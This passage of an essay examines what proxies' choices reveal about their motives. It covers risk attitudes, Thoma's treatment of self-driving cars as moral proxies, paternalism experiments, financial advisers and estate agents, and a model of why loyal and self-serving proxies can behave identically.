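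Stone and colleagues explain these results with *social values theory*, which holds that people weigh many considerations when they decide for themselves but mostly follow the norm for that kind of situation when they decide for someone else. Society approves of caution about physical safety and of boldness in romance, which the researchers had confirmed beforehand by asking 309 other students which choices their friends would approve of and what their "ideal self" would do. In the main experiment, choices for oneself and for a friend tended to differ most in the dilemmas with the strongest norms, although twelve dilemmas are too few to establish this firmly.

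A second experiment, with 312 students, used three public health threats, including an outbreak of bird flu. Students who decided for a friend were more cautious than they were for themselves. Students who predicted a friend's behaviour expected the friend to be less cautious than themselves. So the students' extra caution for their friends did not come from a belief that their friends wanted it.

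People's choices for others may reveal values that their own behaviour hides. In the preliminary survey, students said their ideal selves would take fewer risks with their safety than their actual selves (30% against 43%) and more risks in romance (63% against 34%). Their choices for friends leaned in the same directions. Someone who is too shy to ask a stranger to dance, but tells her friend to do it, may be showing what she thinks a person ought to do, or only what she thinks other people would approve of. The survey can't separate these explanations, because students' ideals and the approval they expected mostly pointed the same way. Stone and colleagues also suggest that a friend who asks for a decision may want support in doing what society recommends, in which case the chooser is doing what the friend asked.

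People may follow norms partly to avoid blame, like a baseball manager who goes by the book so nobody can blame him for a loss. Few experiments have tested this. Batteux and colleagues describe one in which people took more risk when investing for others than for themselves. The difference disappeared when the researchers made them accountable for their decisions.

### What a cautious choice reveals

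An onlooker who sees a proxy choose the certain loss of two years for Thoma's patient could explain the choice in several ways. The proxy may dislike risk and have chosen as she would for herself, or she may know that the patient dislikes it. She may know nothing about him and be following a rule of caution like Buchak's. She may also be afraid of blame, because everyone will know she accepted the gamble if it fails, whereas if she refuses it, nobody will find out whether it would have succeeded. Or she may not be cautious, and think that losing 18 years is more than ten times as bad as losing two.

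The onlooker could rule out some of these explanations by changing the situation. A proxy who was deferring to the patient or following Buchak's rule would switch to the gamble if she learned that he loved taking risks, but a proxy acting on her own dislike of risk would not. If nobody could discover the proxy's choice, fear of others' blame would no longer influence her, though she might still expect to blame herself.

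The onlooker could also measure how much caution the proxy applied by increasing the certain loss until she preferred the gamble. If every year counts equally, a risk-neutral proxy would switch at 1.8 years, one with *r*(*p*) = *p*² at 3.42, and one at Buchak's limit at about 4.3. The onlooker could tell from the switching point how cautious her choices were, but not whether the caution came from her, the patient or a rule.

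An onlooker probably learns more from a proxy who accepts the gamble than from one who refuses it. Fear of blame, Buchak's rule and the social norm for medical decisions all favour the safe treatment, so a proxy who gambles probably either believes the patient would want to or doesn't much mind the risk herself. In romance, where the norm favours boldness, the cautious choice is more informative. A man who advises his friend not to ask the stranger to dance goes against the usual advice, so he must have some reason of his own, such as something he knows about the friend or the stranger.

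### A proxy for one user or for thousands

Buchak extends her cautious rule to choices that affect many people, including future generations, whose attitudes to risk we can't know. She concludes, for example, that climate policy should give great weight to the worst possible outcomes. Mogensen argues that this conclusion doesn't follow from respect for people's attitudes, because it's unclear how to combine the attitudes of a group.

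He imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who each have a welfare of 5. We could leave them as they are or flip a coin that would give one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both have the cautious risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*². The coin flip is worth only 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each of them, so both would rather keep what they have. But the flip is certain to raise their total welfare from 10 to 11. A proxy who works out what each option is worth to each person, and then adds those values, will leave them alone. A proxy who adds up their welfare first will flip the coin, however cautious she is, because the total involves no risk.

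Mogensen thinks that respect for people's attitudes to risk favours evaluating the options for each person before adding up across people. But this method may break down when our choices affect how many people will exist, as choices about the distant future do. Adding up welfare first avoids that problem but ignores people's attitudes to risk.

Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, finds a similar conflict in the design of machines such as self-driving cars. Since these machines can't bear moral responsibility, she treats them as *moral proxies* that act on behalf of people. The *moral proxy problem* is to decide which people they act for. A self-driving car might act for its owner, who would otherwise have been driving, or for its designers or regulators, who can control the behaviour of thousands of cars at once.

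Suppose a computer system that coordinates rescue teams can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. A risk-neutral system would send the team to the second accident, where it would save 1.5 people on average. Thoma believes that many human coordinators would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. A coordinator with the cautious function *r*(*p*) = *p*² would also choose the first, because she would value the gamble at only 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives.

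Suppose a designer has to settle a hundred such decisions at once, and the accidents are independent of each other. If the system always plays safe, it will save 100 people. If it always gambles, it will save 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Good and bad luck largely cancel out over a hundred accidents, so even a designer with the same cautious function should prefer the gambles. Together they are worth about 142 lives to her.

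Thoma gives another example, in which a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing one person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. She thinks many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

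She argues that we can't avoid the problem by saying the car acts for both its owner and its designers, because they would give it different instructions. Acting for the owner respects reasonable disagreement about risk, and the car could have a setting for its owner's attitude. Owners may also feel responsible for what their cars do and live with the memory of an accident. But if many owners choose caution, more people will almost certainly die.

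Acting for the designers avoids those deaths, and designers do make thousands of decisions at once. But it gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and makes owners live with the results of choices they would have rejected. Thoma doesn't say which solution is better in general.

Under the standard approach, engineers give a system a measure of success and then program or train it to achieve the highest average score, which makes it risk-neutral. Thoma regards this as a tacit decision to treat the system as a proxy for its designers, one that engineers may make without noticing. So if a rescue system sends its team to the second accident, an onlooker can't conclude that the local authority using it likes to gamble. The choice may not even show that its designers do, if they never considered any attitude to risk other than risk neutrality.

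## Paternalism, honest conviction and self-interest

Suppose a retired teacher asks a financial adviser where to put $50,000, and tells her he wants something cheap that he can leave alone. She recommends an *actively managed* fund, whose managers pick investments to try to beat the market. It charges 2.4% a year, or about $1,200, and pays her a commission. She understood what he wanted, so a wrong guess about his wishes doesn't explain her advice.

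She may think he is too timid with money and would be better off with a fund he doesn't want. Overriding his wishes for his own good would be what philosophers call *paternalism*. She may sincerely believe that managed funds are better for everybody, herself included, or she may want the commission. Her advice could reveal an opinion about how he should live, a belief about investments, or how little his money matters to her compared with her own. More than one of these may be true, and she may not know which of them moved her.

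### Deciding what others may choose

Researchers who want to study paternalism by itself have to remove the proxy's own stake in the outcome. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, did this in a laboratory in Cologne with 303 people they called *choice architects*. Each architect saw several menus of three options meant for a later participant, the *chooser*. Every option combined a payment on the day with a payment six months later, and the options that paid more on the day paid less overall. One menu looked like this:

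| Option | On the day | Six months later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 | €15 |
| Middle | €2 | €12 | €14 |
| Least patient | €4 | €2 | €6 |

The architect could remove any options, provided she left at least one. Her own pay didn't depend on what she did. She could also write the chooser a message or attach a warning to an option, so she didn't need to remove an option just to express her opinion of it. Removing an option also couldn't spare him the struggle of resisting temptation, because choosers ranked all three options without knowing which were available, and then received the highest-ranked one left.

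Architects removed the least patient option in 32.7% of their decisions, the middle one in 11.6% and the most patient one in 5.1%. About 45% of them imposed a minimum of patience, meaning that they removed something from at least one menu and never removed an option without also removing the less patient ones. Another 38%, whom the researchers called libertarians, never removed anything from these menus. Architects were also 2.9 percentage points more likely to remove an impatient option for every extra euro that it would cost the chooser in total.

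Most architects seem to have meant well. When they removed an option, they judged the smaller menu better for the chooser 65% of the time and worse 26% of the time. Ambuehl and colleagues also checked whether architects simply enjoyed being in control. In one version, options paid out in euros and in a laboratory currency, and only the chooser knew how many euros that currency was worth to him, so architects had no grounds for disapproving of his preferences. The share of decisions in which they both restricted the chooser and thought it would help him fell from 26.0% to 11.7%. Architects may have imposed some of the remaining restrictions to protect choosers from accidental errors.

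Economists often justify this sort of intervention by *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards. If this bias had worried the architects, they should have removed fewer options when the researchers postponed every payment by a week. They removed options at least as often, even though they expected the delay to make choosers more patient. They seem to have disapproved of impatience in general, including when no payment was immediate.

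The architects did, however, take choosers' own views into account. In another version, choosers had described themselves as patient or impatient, and as either happy with that or inclined to regret their decisions. Architects let impatient choosers who had regrets take about €0.31 less on the day than impatient choosers who were content. An architect who cared only about her own idea of right and wrong would have treated both groups alike.

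### Projecting one's lapses or one's ideals

The architects usually knew nothing about the chooser, so their idea of what was good for him had to come from elsewhere. An architect who always takes the cash and wishes she didn't might remove that option to protect him from a weakness she assumes he shares. Ambuehl and colleagues call this *mistakes-projective* paternalism. An architect who saves carefully and is glad of it might remove the same option because she thinks everyone ought to save, which they call *ideals-projective* paternalism.

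To distinguish them, the researchers compared what architects did to choosers with what they chose for themselves. Their model treats a choice as an ideal minus a mistake:

*c* = *u* − *m*

Here *c* is how patiently a person chooses, *u* is how patiently she thinks she should choose, and *m* is the shortfall. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, Anna's ideal is 9 and she falls short by 1, so she chooses 8. Ben's ideal is 6 and he falls short by 3, so he chooses 3. If architects project their mistakes, Ben will restrict other people more than Anna will, because he expects them to fall short as much as he does. If architects project their ideals, Anna will restrict them more, because she holds everyone to a higher standard. If architects set their own case aside and relied on accurate information about the population, their own patience would not be linked to the patience they imposed.

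The test assumes that people who choose patiently tend to have higher ideals and smaller lapses, as Anna does. It would fail if the people with the highest ideals also fell furthest short of them.

The architects had made their own choices online three to six days earlier, for example between €8 soon and €10 some months later. The researchers made these questions look different from the menus and mixed them with questions about gambles, so that the architects wouldn't simply try to be consistent.

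More patient architects imposed more patience. Among those who ever removed an option, the most patient let choosers take about €1 less on the day than the least patient did, where the largest possible difference was €5. This supports ideals projection over mistakes projection on average, though some architects may have projected their mistakes. An onlooker could therefore learn something about an architect's own choices from the limits she set, but not much.

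Later, every architect had to pick a single option for the chooser, so nobody could leave the decision to him. The gap between the most and least patient architects grew to about €1.60, and it was just as large when the researchers included the libertarians. The libertarians' opinions about what was good for other people leaned towards their own preferences as much as anyone else's did, but they didn't impose those opinions when they could avoid it. An architect's own patience also didn't predict whether she was a libertarian. So when a proxy declines to override someone's choice, an onlooker learns something about her respect for other people's decisions, but not what she would have decided.

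A choice architect might apply her ideals to a stranger because she assumes he shares them, or because she thinks they are right whether or not he does. Ambuehl and colleagues count both as ideals-projective, but an architect who only assumes agreement would presumably back down if the stranger told her he disagreed.

The architects in Cologne may have imposed limits largely because they assumed choosers shared their preferences. They showed this false consensus effect, with the least patient architects expecting choosers to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient architects expected. When the researchers held these expectations constant, the link between an architect's own patience and her restrictions fell by about half. In a further analysis that allowed for measurement error, the link was no longer distinguishable from zero. An architect who thinks hardly anyone wants the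 impatient option probably sees little harm in removing it. But among architects who intervened, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter.

Architects who restricted choosers more in the laboratory were also more likely to support taxes and lending rules that would affect only people in another country. Light drinkers supported raising alcohol taxes there more than heavy drinkers did. Those taxes would not change what light drinkers paid, so their support seems to reflect their views about drinking.

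The Cologne architects disapproved of a preference that some choosers really had. In *Free to fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) studied how members of the US public treat someone who is about to choose against his own preferences because he misunderstands the options. Most were willing to give him the information he lacked, but only a minority would take the choice away from him. So a person's reluctance to override someone depends partly on whether she can persuade him instead. A surrogate whose father is unconscious can't talk to him, so overriding his wishes may reveal less about her respect for his freedom than it would if she could.

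### What the proxy does for herself

The Cologne design removed self-interest, but most paid proxies have a stake in what they recommend. A natural way to check their motives is the *own-account comparison*, which sets an agent's choices for herself against her choices for her client. If the teacher's adviser keeps her own savings in the fund she recommended, she probably believes in it, but if she keeps them in a cheap index fund, which holds the whole market, the teacher has reason to be suspicious.

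A difference between what people choose for themselves and what they choose for others doesn't prove selfishness, as a study of doctors shows. In *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, Ubel and colleagues (2011) gave American primary care doctors scenarios about a life-threatening illness with two treatments, one of which offered a better chance of survival but risked unpleasant side effects. They randomly assigned the doctors to say either what they would choose as the patient or what they would recommend to a patient. Doctors who imagined themselves as the patient were more likely to accept the higher risk of death to avoid the side effects.

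The doctors gained nothing by recommending one imaginary treatment over the other, so greed can't explain the difference. They may have believed that most patients care more about survival than doctors do, in which case they were deferring to patients. They may have thought that a doctor's job is to keep people alive, or that a patient's family would forgive a side effect sooner than a death. Or they may have thought patients *ought* to prefer survival, which would make their advice paternalistic. Each doctor answered only one version of the question, so the results show that the role changed doctors' answers on average, but not which doctors would have answered the two versions differently.

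To detect self-interest, an onlooker needs to ask who benefits when an agent chooses differently for a client than for herself. He would expect a selfish agent to do this only when it benefits her and leaves the client worse off.

### Advisers who buy what they sell

Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, applied the comparison to more than 4,000 Canadian financial advisers and almost 500,000 of their clients, using records from 1999 to 2013. Canadian law did not make these advisers fiduciaries, and mutual funds paid them commission, which gave them an incentive to recommend expensive funds. On a typical fund with a charge for early withdrawal, for example, the adviser's side received 5% of the purchase at once and 0.5% of the client's holding every year after that.

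The clients' funds charged an average of 2.35% a year, and after costs the clients earned about 3% a year less than they would have from a passive investment with similar risks. The advisers did about as badly with their own money. Their funds charged an average of 2.44%, and they trailed the market by about 3% a year, even counting the commissions they received on their own purchases. This makes it harder to blame the clients' poor returns on commissions.

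The advisers also had the same habits as their clients, sometimes to a greater degree. They kept only 1.2% of their money in index funds and similar passive funds, and clients kept 1.5%. Both bought funds that had recently done well, a habit that tends to reduce returns. In taxable accounts, advisers turned over 52% of their holdings a year, compared with 34% for clients. These figures come from the 2018 working paper and differ slightly from the published ones.

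These averages could hide advisers who treated their clients differently from themselves, so Linnainmaa and colleagues also matched each adviser with their own clients. Clients' characteristics, including age and risk tolerance, explained about 8% of the variation in the fees they paid. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 26%. An adviser's own habits predicted what their clients had in common, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.31 in the published version. These correlations are modest, and clients clearly differed for other reasons too.

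Individual trades matched much more closely. When an adviser bought a fund for the first time, there was a 45% chance that at least one of their clients bought it for the first time in the same month. For another adviser's clients, the chance never exceeded 4%. Clients might have sought out advisers who thought as they did, so the researchers looked at people who had to change advisers because theirs had died, retired or left the industry. Before the change, about 1% of these clients' purchases coincided with those of their future adviser. Afterwards the figure more than quadrupled, because the clients were following their new adviser.

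Linnainmaa and colleagues found several reasons to doubt that the advisers held expensive funds as a sales technique, so that they could tell clients, "I own this one myself." They followed more than 400 advisers who stopped advising, nearly 90% of whom kept a personal portfolio at the firm. These former advisers no longer had clients to impress, but they still chose managed funds that were as expensive for their type as before. Advisers with large savings of their own would have lost the most by holding bad funds for show, yet their portfolios matched their clients' portfolios more closely than those of other advisers did. Advisers would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more if they had copied their clients' portfolios exactly. The funds they bought only for themselves were the worst of all, which a sales motive would not explain.

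There is therefore strong evidence that the advisers believed in their own advice, since they lost their own money on the strategies they recommended and went on doing so when they had nothing to sell. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite similar evidence from the American housing boom of the 2000s, when middle managers who worked on mortgage-backed investments bought property for themselves. This suggests they hadn't foreseen the crash.

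Advisers' sincerity doesn't clear the industry of blame, however. Linnainmaa and colleagues point out that a firm could profit from bad incentives without asking anyone to lie, by hiring people who honestly believe in expensive funds. They doubt that this explains their own sample, because those advisers ran their own practices and the firms did little screening. But the market could select for the same beliefs. An adviser who believed in index funds would earn much less commission and might not stay in business, leaving the advisers who believed in expensive funds. In that case, the teacher's adviser sincerely believes what she tells him, but he hears it from her because commissions kept advisers like her in business.

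Some advisers were probably selfish. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero wrote in *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of the study, that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests, although most invested like their clients. The evidence describes the typical adviser at two Canadian firms, so the teacher can't use it to determine whether his own adviser is typical.

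The difference matters to the client because a ban on commissions might change a selfish adviser's advice, but one who sincerely held mistaken beliefs would keep recommending the same funds. His own adviser has revealed a belief about how markets work, which evidence could correct. She could be wrong about markets and still care a great deal about his welfare.

### Estate agents selling their own homes

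An estate agent selling a client's house faces a different temptation, which is to sell too soon. Suppose a house would fetch $300,000 today or $11,100 (3.7%) more if the seller waited, and the seller pays a 6% commission, of which the agent keeps a quarter. The seller gains about $10,400 by waiting, while the agent gains about $170 in return for more viewings and the risk that the sale falls through. She does better by persuading the client to accept today's offer and moving on to another house. If the house were hers, she would keep most of the extra money, and waiting would be worth the trouble.

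Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared houses that American real estate agents owned with houses they sold for clients. After controlling for the characteristics in their data, they found that agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. If agents had honestly believed that a quick sale was best, they should have sold their own houses quickly too. Instead, they waited when they stood to gain by it and apparently encouraged clients not to, as we would expect if they were acting out of self-interest. The Canadian advisers, by contrast, had treated themselves no better than their clients.

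The evidence on estate agents has since become much weaker. Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, suspected that agents' houses were better than others in ways that standard property records miss. A record might give the number of bedrooms and the floor area but leave out a new kitchen or a good view that the advertisement would mention. They therefore added the wording of the advertisements to the analysis. In the working paper, *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (2018), agents' houses in Phoenix and Atlanta seemed to sell for 3% to 4% more, but the premium disappeared when the researchers included the text.

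If they are right, agents got more for their own houses because they owned nicer houses. The incentive to rush clients would still exist, but the higher price would no longer be evidence that agents act on it. The extra days on the market aren't conclusive either. An agent selling her own home may not have to start a new job in another city, so she may be able to wait for a good offer when many of her clients can't.

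### Where the comparison breaks down

The dispute about houses shows that the own-account comparison requires the agent and the client to face the same choice in similar circumstances. Otherwise, a difference between their choices may reflect their circumstances rather than the agent's motives.

Differences in wealth and age make it hard to compare financial advisers' portfolios with their clients'. The Canadian advisers had an average of Can$112,100 in their accounts, about twice as much as their clients, and reported higher salaries and more tolerance for risk. An adviser of 40 who holds mostly shares and steers a widow of 80 towards bonds is doing her job. If she put the widow in the same shares, the match would count as a sign of sincerity, when it might show that she hadn't thought about the widow at all. Linnainmaa and colleagues' results on fees avoid much of this problem, because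 they compared each fund's cost with the cost of other funds of the same type. It is hard to see why someone should pay more for a similar fund because she is richer or younger.

Differences in knowledge can mislead too. Linnainmaa and colleagues mention a study by Bronnenberg and colleagues, who found that pharmacists and chefs were less likely than other shoppers to buy national brands when a shop's cheaper version was available. Suppose a pharmacist buys the cheap painkiller for herself but hands a customer the branded one. She may want the higher profit, or she may know that he distrusts the cheap version and wouldn't take it. If she told him that the ingredients are the same, and still pushed the brand after he asked for the cheap one, it would be harder to find an innocent explanation.

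The comparison also assumes that the agent's choices for herself reflect what she thinks best, but people often fall short of their own standards. A doctor who smokes may still tell her patients to stop. She gains nothing by advising them to do what she doesn't, and her advice is not insincere. In the terms of the Cologne experiment, she knows that her own choice contains a mistake and is trying to help her patients avoid it.

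A match can be just as misleading when the agent gains from having her clients do what she does. Suppose an adviser owns shares in a small company that few people trade. If she persuades fifty clients to buy them, the price will probably rise, and she can sell. Because she bought what she recommended, an onlooker who compared only her portfolio with her clients' would think her sincere, unless he also saw when she sold.

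Many proxies never face a comparable choice for themselves. A children's doctor will never again be a child, a public defender may never stand trial, and a professional guardian who decides about ventilators for strangers may be 45 and in good health. Researchers can still ask such people what they would want, as Ubel and colleagues asked their doctors, but a guardian who says she would refuse a ventilator doesn't have to refuse one, and she may change her mind when she is ill. The Canadian advisers' purchases were convincing evidence of their beliefs because acting on those beliefs cost them about 3% a year.

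## What behaviour alone can and cannot separate

When a proxy's choices for herself can't serve as a comparison, an observer has only her choices for the principal as evidence. A simple model shows how much he can learn from them.

Suppose a proxy has to pick one of two options, A or B, and three numbers describe her:

- *b* is the probability, in her opinion, that the principal wants A.
- *w* is 1 if she favours A herself and 0 if she favours B.
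- *λ* (lambda) is the weight she gives to her own disposition, from 0 to 1.

She picks A when

(1 − λ)*b* + λ*w* > ½

and B when the left-hand side, which we can call her score for A, is below ½. If λ is 0, she is completely loyal and picks whatever she thinks the principal is more likely to want. If λ is 1, she ignores the principal.

The number *w* records which option the proxy favours but not why. She may want A for herself, think it would be good for the principal, or find it easier to defend if things go wrong. So a proxy with a high λ isn't necessarily selfish. For example, a surrogate who follows the best-interests standard is supposed to give weight to her own judgement of what is good for the patient. The model also leaves out slips, since it assumes that the proxy always picks the option that her beliefs and disposition jointly favour.

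### A single choice

Suppose an onlooker sees a proxy pick A, and the proxy gave her own disposition some weight. Her score is a weighted average of *b* and *w*, so it lies between 0 and 1, and since she picked A it must be above ½. Say it is 0.8. A loyal proxy's score is her belief, so one who thinks there is an 80% chance that the principal wants A also scores 0.8 and picks A. The same reasoning works for any other score, and for a choice of B.

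For every choice a self-serving proxy could make, a loyal proxy with suitable beliefs would make the same one. Likewise, any choice by a loyal proxy could have come from someone who was pleasing herself. The two explanations are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they predict exactly the same behaviour. This is true even of an adviser who cares only about her commission and knows that her client would hate the fund she sells him, because a loyal adviser who was certain that he wanted it would sell it too.

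The proof doesn't make the two explanations equally likely. If the client had written to the adviser that morning asking for something cheap, it would be hard to believe she was certain he wanted an expensive fund. But an onlooker who reasons this way is relying on the letter as evidence of what she believed, which he couldn't have learned from the sale.

### Three assistants and a hint

Ruth, Omar and Lena are personal assistants to three different employers. Each has to get their employer to a meeting in another city, by night train (option A) or by plane (option B), and none of the employers has said which they prefer.

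Ruth and Lena are both loyal, and each thinks there is a 70% chance that her employer would prefer the train, so each has a score of 0.7. Omar has no idea what his employer wants, so his *b* is 0.5, but he loves trains and gives his own disposition a weight of 0.4. His score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. All three book the train.

Each employer then mentions that he slept badly on his last night train. Ruth and Omar both think that an employer who wanted to fly would be 3.5 times as likely to say this as one who wanted the train, so they should divide their odds on the train by 3.5. Ruth's odds fall from 2.33 (0.7 to 0.3) to 0.67, a probability of 40%. Omar's odds were even, so his probability falls from 50% to 22%. Lena thinks her employer was mostly making conversation, so she divides her odds by only 1.5 and still thinks there is a 61% chance that he wants the train.

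Finally, each employer says, "Book the plane." The table shows the probability each assistant assigns to the train at each stage, the resulting score for the train, and the booking.

| | Ruth (λ = 0) | Omar (λ = 0.4, favours the train) | Lena (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hint | Belief 0.70, score 0.70: train | Belief 0.50, score 0.70: train | Belief 0.70, score 0.70: train |
| After the hint | Belief 0.40, score 0.40: plane | Belief 0.22, score 0.53: train | Belief 0.61, score 0.61: train |
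| After the order | Belief 0, score 0: plane | Belief 0, score 0.40: plane | Belief 0, score 0: plane |

Omar's disposition doesn't show when the order is clear. He likes trains as much as ever, but with a weight of 0.4, his score can't exceed ½ when he is certain that his employer wants to fly. In this model, only a proxy with a λ above ½ disobeys a clear order. An employer who tests his assistants by checking whether they do as they are told would find all three equally obedient.

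Vague instructions expose dispositions much more easily. When a proxy thinks the principal is equally likely to want either option, even a tiny weight on her own disposition decides her choice. With λ = 0.01, a train-lover's score for the train is 0.505, so she books it. She would also book it with λ = 1, so her choice shows which option she favours but very little about how much weight she gives her own disposition. To infer even that much, an onlooker has to know that she was undecided about what the principal wanted. Ruth and Lena also booked the train when their instructions were vague, but because they thought their employers would like it.

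The hint distinguishes Omar from Ruth but not from Lena. Omar is overriding what he believes his employer wants, and Lena is sincerely misreading what hers wants, yet they have made the same booking at every stage. Asking them to predict what their employers wanted would distinguish them if they answered honestly, because Omar would say the plane and Lena would say the train.

More hints would also separate these two. If each assistant treated every new hint like the first, Omar would switch to the plane after the second and Lena only after the third. But no series of hints could separate Omar from a loyal assistant who had started out more confident. If we rearrange the rule for choosing A, a proxy who favours A picks it whenever

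*b* ÷ (1 − *b*) > 1 − 2λ

The left-hand side is her odds on A. A loyal proxy books the train only if these odds are above 1, while Omar books it if they are above 0.2. So Omar, starting with even odds, behaves like a loyal assistant who starts with odds of five to one, or an 83% belief in A. If both interpret each hint in the same way, each hint divides their odds by the same number, and both switch to the plane once the hints have together divided the odds by more than five. Someone who saw their bookings after every possible hint could not tell which of them loved trains without knowing what they had believed at the start.

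### Four tests

There are several things an onlooker can do besides watching, and each depends on an assumption that may be false.

One test is to vary the evidence, as the employers' hint did by accident. It assumes that the onlooker knows what the proxy believed at first and how strongly she took the evidence to count. If he knows both, he can even calculate λ by strengthening the evidence until she switches, because her odds at that point equal 1 − 2λ. Omar's odds are 0.2, so his λ is 0.4. The onlooker may mistake Lena for Omar if he doesn't know how the proxy interprets the evidence, and may mistake the confident loyal assistant for Omar if he doesn't know her starting belief. Evidence with an obvious strength, such as a list of the employer's last twenty bookings, would make the first mistake less likely, although the proxy could still think that those trips were different.

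Another test is to vary the principal. The guardian who refused a ventilator for Mr Adams and accepted one for Mrs Brown can't have been following only her own taste in treatments. The test relies on the proxy having no mistaken beliefs about people in general. A loyal assistant who thinks that five in six travellers like night trains would make the same bookings for every employer as Omar, who thinks that half of them do. The Canadian financial advisers' own habits showed up in all their clients' portfolios, and the evidence suggests that this was mostly because of what the advisers believed about funds.

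Feedback can help tell the two assistants apart. Suppose both learn afterwards what each employer would have preferred, and half of the employers wanted to fly. The loyal assistant should lower her estimate and start booking more flights. Omar already believed this, so he has nothing to correct. But she may explain the complaints away, and then her choices will still look like his. A proxy may also care more about some principals than others, so that her λ differs between them.

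The onlooker can also pay the proxy to predict what the principal wants. The economist Charles Manski argues in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that researchers should ask people directly for their expectations, as probabilities. He mentions that specialists in educational testing have proposed scoring rules under which students get the highest expected mark by answering honestly. One such rule pays €10 × (1 − error²), where the error is the difference between the probability the proxy gives for the train and the truth, which is 1 if the employer wanted the train and 0 if he didn't.

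Omar puts the chance at 22%. He can expect to earn about €8.27 if he reports that figure, but only €6.78 if he reports 61% to look like Lena. An onlooker who learned that Omar booked the train despite putting the chance at 22% could conclude, within the model, that he favours the train and gives his own disposition a weight of at least 0.36.

This test works only if the proxy wants the money more than she wants to look loyal, and she might give up €1.49 to keep her job. It also requires the principal to reveal the truth eventually, which an unconscious father can't do. A proxy who dislikes risk may report a probability closer to 50% than the one she believes, because that makes her earnings more predictable. And a proxy who has convinced herself that the principal wants what she wants will report that belief honestly.

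Finally, the onlooker can look at choices where the principal has no preference. If Omar's employer doesn't care how he travels, loyalty gives Omar no reason to prefer one option over another, so his booking should follow his own taste. One booking proves little, because he may have tossed a coin, but coin tosses would produce ten train bookings in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

The test assumes that the employer means it when he says he doesn't mind, and that his assistant believes him. Employers can say this out of politeness, and a loyal assistant who suspects that hers slightly prefers the train will book trains every time. She may also take whatever the booking site lists first, so the observer should shuffle the list. Even when the test works, it shows only that the assistant favours trains, not whether she would book them for an employer who does mind.

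The tests work better in combination. The onlooker can measure *b* with paid predictions and learn *w* from the proxy's choices for indifferent principals, then use both to interpret what the proxy does after a hint. His conclusion depends on the assumptions behind every test he uses, though he may notice if their results conflict.

### Beliefs that come from the proxy's own preferences

Projection links *b* and *w*, which we have so far treated as separate. A proxy who knows little about the principal can reasonably take her own preference as evidence of his, so her preference affects her belief about what he wants.

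To include this in the model, let *e* be the belief that she would hold on the evidence about the principal alone, and let α (alpha) be the weight of her own preference in forming her actual belief:

*b* = (1 − α)*e* + α*w*

Substituting this into her score gives her own preference a total weight of λ + α − λα. Swapping λ and α leaves this weight unchanged, so anyone who sees only her choices can't tell them apart. A loyal proxy with α = 0.4 makes the same choices as a proxy with λ = 0.4 who doesn't project, if they favour the same option and have the same evidence.

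Ruth may be an example. Perhaps she knew nothing about her employer's tastes, loves trains as much as Omar does, and arrived at 70% by projecting (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1). She and Omar would then have had the same evidence, tastes and score. Paid predictions would still distinguish them, since she would report 70% and he would report 50%, but they wouldn't show that her 70% came from her own love of trains.

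The onlooker would be right to infer from Ruth's first booking that she loves trains, but wrong to infer that she puts her own tastes before her employer's, since she corrected her belief and booked the plane when the hint arrived. A more stubborn projector might go back to her own preference each time she formed a belief. After the hint, her evidence alone would put the chance that her employer wanted the train at 22%, but projection would raise it to 53%, so she would honestly predict the train and book it. The onlooker could not tell her apart from Lena by their bookings.

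To find out whether a proxy's belief about another person's wishes came from projection, a researcher would need to change the proxy's own preferences and see whether her predictions change too. He might give half of a large group of assistants an enjoyable free trip on a night train, then ask all of them what their employers would like. Nobody can run an equivalent experiment on a daughter's views about ventilators.

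### The same problem in economics and computer science

The same difficulty arises when people choose for themselves based on beliefs that an onlooker can't see, because their choices depend on those beliefs as well as on what they want.

Manski illustrates this with the *ultimatum game*, an experiment in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer an even split, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski imagines proposers of six types. Some want only to maximise their own money, and others care equally about both players. Each kind may hold one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. If they are dividing $12, his formulas give these offers:

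| Proposer's belief about acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Even an offer of nothing has a 50% chance, rising to certainty at $6 | $3 | $6 |
| The chance rises from zero to certainty at $6 | $6 | $6 |
| The chance rises steadily from zero, reaching certainty only at $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer $6, and two of those four are selfish. An onlooker who sees an even split can't tell whether the proposer is being fair or is afraid of rejection, just as he can't tell whether Lena and Omar have the same reason for booking a train.

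Economists usually get round this by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which leaves only their preferences to infer. Manski finds the assumption hard to defend, because ordinary people face the same difficulties in learning the facts as economists do. With surrogates, it would mean assuming that a daughter knows what her father wants, but the studies of couples and families show that surrogates are often wrong. Being wrong about people's beliefs can also mislead researchers about their values. In Manski's analysis of education, young people may ignore their ability when they estimate how much schooling will increase their earnings. A researcher who assumes that they consider it may wrongly conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings.

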